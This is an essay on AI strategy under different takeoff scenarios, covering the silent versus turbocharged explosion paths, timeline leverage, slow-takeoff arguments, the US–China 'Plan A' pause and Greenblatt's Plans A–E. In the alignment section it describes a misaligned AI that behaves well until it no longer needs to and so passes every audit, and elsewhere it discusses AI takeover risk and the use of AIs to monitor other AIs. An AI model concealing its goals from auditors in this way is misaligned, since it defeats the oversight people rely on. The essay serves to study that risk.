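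On the silent path, L + T − D is zero or less, and in the turbocharged economy it is well above zero. The third path only requires one kind of AI to spread early, so D could be short for decision-making tools and still long for hospitals and factories.

The events of 2026 don't clearly favour the first path or the second. AI research sped up inside Anthropic while American output grew at an ordinary rate, which fits a silent explosion. But AI also received more than $1 trillion of investment and led the US government to control the release of new models, so the world was aware of it.

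### Should everyone plan for the silent path?

Many people in AI safety concentrate on AGI and ignore the changes that might come before it. Forethought describes this as an implicit bet on the silent path. There are good reasons to make the bet. If AI has caused little visible trouble, few others will be preparing for superintelligence, so each additional person can achieve more. Institutions will be roughly the same as today's, so they are easier to plan around. Time will also be shortest on this path, so work that people put off may never get done.

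These reasons can outweigh a low probability. Suppose the same work does k times as much good on the silent path as on the others. It then makes sense to focus on the silent path if its probability is higher than

1 / (1 + k)

If k is 1, the threshold is 50%. If k is 3, it falls to 25%, so someone could think a silent explosion is unlikely and still be right to prepare mainly for one.

Forethought disputes both the probability and k. On the probability, it argues that today's AI already seems close to powering important changes and that technologies rarely improve in large jumps. Adoption can also be quick, as with smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation, which each went from niche to wide use in less than a decade. On k, Forethought finds many of the proposals for the silent path underwhelming, though it isn't very confident in that judgement. It also sees extra leverage on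 the other paths, because only people living before the first transformation can influence it, while later ones will probably have more people working on them and perhaps enormous amounts of AI labour. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture.

The argument about adoption is weak against anyone who expects superintelligence in 2028, because "less than a decade" can still be far too slow. The division of labour between earlier and later people also assumes that some time will pass between the first transformation and superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. Forethought's complaint about the proposals is harder to answer. A neglected problem offers no leverage if nobody can do anything useful about it in the time available, and k could then be below 1.

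### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

A similar argument applies to when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2028, few people will have worked on making it safe, and researchers who know the staff of the leading companies can still get their ideas adopted. By 2040, governments may run the main projects, or the leading companies may be Chinese, either of which would leave those researchers with less influence.

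However, a later date gives resources time to grow. Donors can invest their money, and experienced researchers can train others. If takeoff is also slower, safety organisations might have several years to use AI systems that do research as well as humans, and they could add these systems far faster than they can recruit people.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on what happens instead:

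benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

A later arrival could give governments time to guard against coups and wars, making a future without a takeover more valuable. If that future were worth 25% more with superintelligence arriving in 2035 than in 2028 (an invented figure), cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.25 points in the 2028 case. But the extra years also leave more time for an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, so a future without a takeover could instead be worth less if superintelligence comes later.

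Which dates to prepare for depends on who is preparing. Researchers who already understand the leading models can contribute immediately, so they have good reason to focus on early dates. A foundation with billions of dollars would struggle to spend them well in 18 months, so it can probably do more by preparing for the mid-2030s. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish after the dates Kokotajlo and his colleagues now consider most likely.

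### What can't wait for superintelligence?

If the first superintelligence is safe, people could in principle ask it to solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this won't always work. They imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, while people still think at their usual speed. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

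Some dangers, such as new weapons, may appear before a superintelligence that could help with them. Some opportunities will also close early, because companies and countries will agree to share power more readily before they know who will come out ahead. Slow institutions also need years to reform. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies now, and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI tools.

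Their argument implies an exception to Forethought's advice to postpone other preparations on the silent path. A sudden intelligence explosion could leave one company or government with most of the world's power, so an agreement to share that power would have to exist beforehand.

### Five choices compared

| Choice | If superintelligence arrives in a calm world | If disruption comes first |
|---|---|---|
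| Alignment methods | They have to work almost at once | Developers can improve them through experience with weaker AI |
| Laws | Pass modest ones now | Draft stronger ones for a crisis |
| Officials | Persuade those in office | Prepare their successors too |
| Transparency about internal models | Perhaps the only warning outsiders get | Helps people understand what they are already seeing |
| Useful applications | Little time to spread | Could strengthen defences and decision-making |

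**Alignment.** Researchers at Anthropic have described improving alignment by repeated correction. They audit a model during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again. If the same failures keep returning, they change plans.

Suppose each round takes six weeks. A developer could complete 17 rounds in two years but fewer than three in four months, which is about the length of T in *AI 2027*. Experience therefore helps much more in a disrupted world. But some failures may stay hidden, as Kokotajlo points out in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. A clever, misaligned AI could behave well until it no longer needed to, and every audit before then would find nothing wrong. He also expects several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, any of which could force developers to stop and redo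 their work. A long calm period with weaker AI might then leave them overconfident. Better ways to detect concealed goals would be valuable on either path. So would AI that can do trustworthy safety research, which is more urgent on the silent path.

A law that legislators plan to write after a crisis is useless if superintelligence arrives before the crisis. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a compromise, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. People who disagree about AI would settle in advance on events that would make them all more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept the deal because sceptics don't expect these events and people worried about AI do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers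 have already passed several supposed red lines almost without comment.

Choosing the trigger is also difficult. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and his colleagues, American unemployment reaches only about 12% in 2030. On the silent path, AI could take over AI research without setting off an unemployment trigger, however low its threshold. A trigger based on how much AI research is done by AI would work on both paths, as long as outsiders could check the figure.

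Kokotajlo suggests that governments could also require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. If companies would otherwise split it equally, as Korinek and McKelvey assumed, the rule would cut research computing by 60% and give customers 60% more. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, its research would run about ten months behind where it would have been without the rule. Unusually, the rule could lengthen L and T while shortening D, which would extend the period of visible disruption at both ends. However, companies would have a strong incentive to disguise research as work for customers.

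The answer affects which officials AI safety work should try to persuade. The next American president takes office in January 2029. If superintelligence arrives before then, the officials now in power will make the important decisions, and plans that rely on a wiser successor will come too late. If AI greatly speeds up economic growth first, Forethought expects that quite different groups may be in power by the time AGI arrives. Career officials are a sensible audience in both cases because many of them stay when governments change. Persuading officials also takes time, because a minister's adviser with twenty other priorities is unlikely to change her mind about superintelligence after one half-hour meeting.

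If AI doesn't visibly disrupt society before superintelligence arrives, companies' reports on their internal progress could be almost the only sign of danger, so transparency would matter more. Cotra told Wiblin that companies resist sharing this evidence because they fear for their competitive position, intellectual property and reputation. She still thinks public disclosure may be essential, because a small government agency may not be able to interpret the evidence fast enough, and if only the agency has it, the public won't understand enough to raise an alarm.

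An AI company that reports how much of its research AI is doing gives a warning without helping competitors very much. Publishing the research itself would make safety claims easier to check but would also spread the methods, which could be very dangerous if Byrnes is right that a much more efficient algorithm is still to be discovered.

**Useful applications.** Forethought suggests that people could change the order of events, and it considers the silent path unusually dangerous. If that path is likely but not inevitable, speeding up applications that contribute little to superintelligence could help society avoid it. Good candidates include tools for forecasting, negotiation and checking AI safety work. Selling more AI of every kind is a worse approach, because the income pays for the next model and shortens L.

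Buterin favours defensive technologies because he doesn't know whether superintelligence is near. His list includes secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software works as intended, protection against pandemics, and secure food supplies. All of these would be worth having even if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Mowshowitz agrees they are good but thinks they would be far from enough against superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations, which has written five scenarios for advanced AI, likewise recommends stronger cybersecurity, economies and institutions. It adds that openly available models can keep power from concentrating, but only a society with robust defences can manage the misuse they allow.

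Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop of 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They mapped two very different futures for work and the economy, then looked for steps worth taking in 2026 in either case.

Transparency about internal models, tests for hidden misalignment and better defences pass this test most easily. Whistleblower protection, also on Kokotajlo's list, probably passes too, since employees are likely to see a silent explosion before anyone else. Plans that rely on public anger or a new government can pass it only if disruption comes first.

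### Is a slow takeoff the safest kind?

Altman wrote in an OpenAI statement that many people at the company believed "the safest quadrant" combined short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines* here means that AGI arrives soon. The two writers of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tried to construct the best case for this view, although neither of them fully accepted it. Their argument has four steps:

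1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because society has time to respond and developers can use each model to help align the next.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. A year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and regulators can respond to real events.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely.

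The second step is the least obvious. Only a few companies were at the frontier then. All were Western and most were openly concerned about safety, so the writers thought coordination would be easier then than later. They also worried about a compute overhang, a stock of chips already in place when a better way to use them appears. If researchers stop training large models for ten years while factories keep making chips, whoever starts again can leap ahead. Developing AI early would use up the overhang more gradually.

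One commenter replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. He said a company can only choose whether to go faster now. He guessed that acceleration would cut the chance of survival from 1% to zero if alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, but might raise it from 5% to 50% if overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky. If both scenarios are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance from 3% to about 25%.

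That result depends almost entirely on the guesses. If delay gave people a 50% chance in the first world instead of 1%, it would be the slightly better option, at 27.5% against 25%.

Another commenter estimated that if algorithms matter about as much as better chips, pausing for six months now might leave three fewer months during takeoff. Not pausing is then worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month before it. A third commenter thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would easily justify not pausing. But early safety work can also determine how well people use the later months, so the two values aren't independent.

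The investment boom has weakened the argument about overhangs. AI companies used the chips that already existed, but they also paid for many new data centres, so any sudden improvement in algorithms can now run on far more hardware.

A slow takeoff may not be safer, even if people could choose one. It gives more projects time to build advanced AI, and each one could go wrong. If ten projects each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of their AI, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did. A safe AI wouldn't necessarily stop other projects from losing control of theirs, since its makers might have designed it to respect other people's freedom to build their own. Advanced systems with different owners or goals could also compete, and their owners might remove safeguards to keep up.

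The institutions that are supposed to use the extra time may be weakened by then. Forethought acknowledges that very rapid economic growth could bring a growing class of unemployed people, secretive decisions by small elites, and new technologies that trigger wars. People might also come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody would dare switch it off.

A gradual danger is also easier to ignore. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because there was a clear moment after which it would be too late. In a slow takeoff, developers may take many small steps and never find a reason to stop before the next one.

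These objections show that time alone doesn't make people safe, but they don't make a sudden takeoff attractive. With several years of slightly dangerous AI, people can at least run experiments, notice a reckless project and try to restrain it. If takeoff lasts a few months, a single company might have to get everything right with the methods it already has.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a proposal for gaining that time deliberately. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

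Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published:

- **Buy time** by preventing intelligence explosions and letting AI improve at a more ordinary pace.
- **Publish AI research**, including how companies train their models and what values they try to give them, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- **Spread AI widely**, so that other companies and countries can catch up and no small group controls all the most capable systems.
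- **Make the progress reversible**, by destroying data centres built under the agreement if it collapses. Otherwise the race would restart with far more computing power than before.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries could check each other's compliance without having to trust each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. They can locate most existing chips through sales records and electricity use. The planners think governments could find 98.5% of them and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could monitor the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

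In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in secure data centres, use AIs from other companies and countries to monitor them, and have them work on alignment for several years. If alignment remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue, but it can't safely last forever. The planners estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Alexander also notes that arms control agreements tend to break down.

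The plan's odds are poor even by the planners' own estimates. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the individual planners give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The paper's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs.

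That is a large assumption. In the scenario, several scares like the one over Claude Mythos convince the American government that it is losing control. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 a wise president offers China a deal. Plan A therefore depends on political alarm, but not mass unemployment, before the intelligence explosion. Most of the economic disruption in the scenario comes after the agreement, once AI has stayed near human level long enough for society to use it, so Plan A would in effect turn a silent path into a turbocharged economy.

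The timetable is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's own later forecast. By November he thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, more than a year before that president would take office. In July he had said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would avoid waiting for a treaty, but the present government would still have to act.

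Alarm might also lead to a different policy. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a frightened government wouldn't take over the AI companies, using powers such as the Defense Production Act. Politicians competing to look toughest might find that simpler than a bargain with China. The question is reasonable, since officials turned to their existing powers in June 2026.

Mowshowitz collects several objections to Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He would prefer to shut down AI development, but thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to do so. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the plan's controls a recipe for authoritarianism and sees no convincing model of a software-driven intelligence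 explosion. Others doubt that China would accept permanent inferiority or that America would accept equality. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan as written, but he thinks it deserves serious consideration.

Like the political economist Andrew Hall, Alexander thinks that politicians in a crisis adopt whichever plausible plan is ready. That is a good reason to write the plan now, whatever its chances. Writing it now helps only if the crisis comes early enough for politicians to use it.

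In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked responses by the political will they require. He later helped write *AI 2040*, which labels its alternatives with similar letters.

| Greenblatt's plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years |
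| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small safety team with little support from its company | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The gap suggests that building political will could greatly reduce the risk. Yet he recommended that most effort go into improving Plans C and D, because people were more likely to face the conditions those plans assume. A silent explosion would probably create the same conditions, with company staff making most of the decisions and having a few months at best to make them.

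However, some work on Plan A can't wait for political will. If the monitoring devices take two years to develop and a president asks for them in 2029, engineers need to start in 2027, before anyone knows whether the president will ask.
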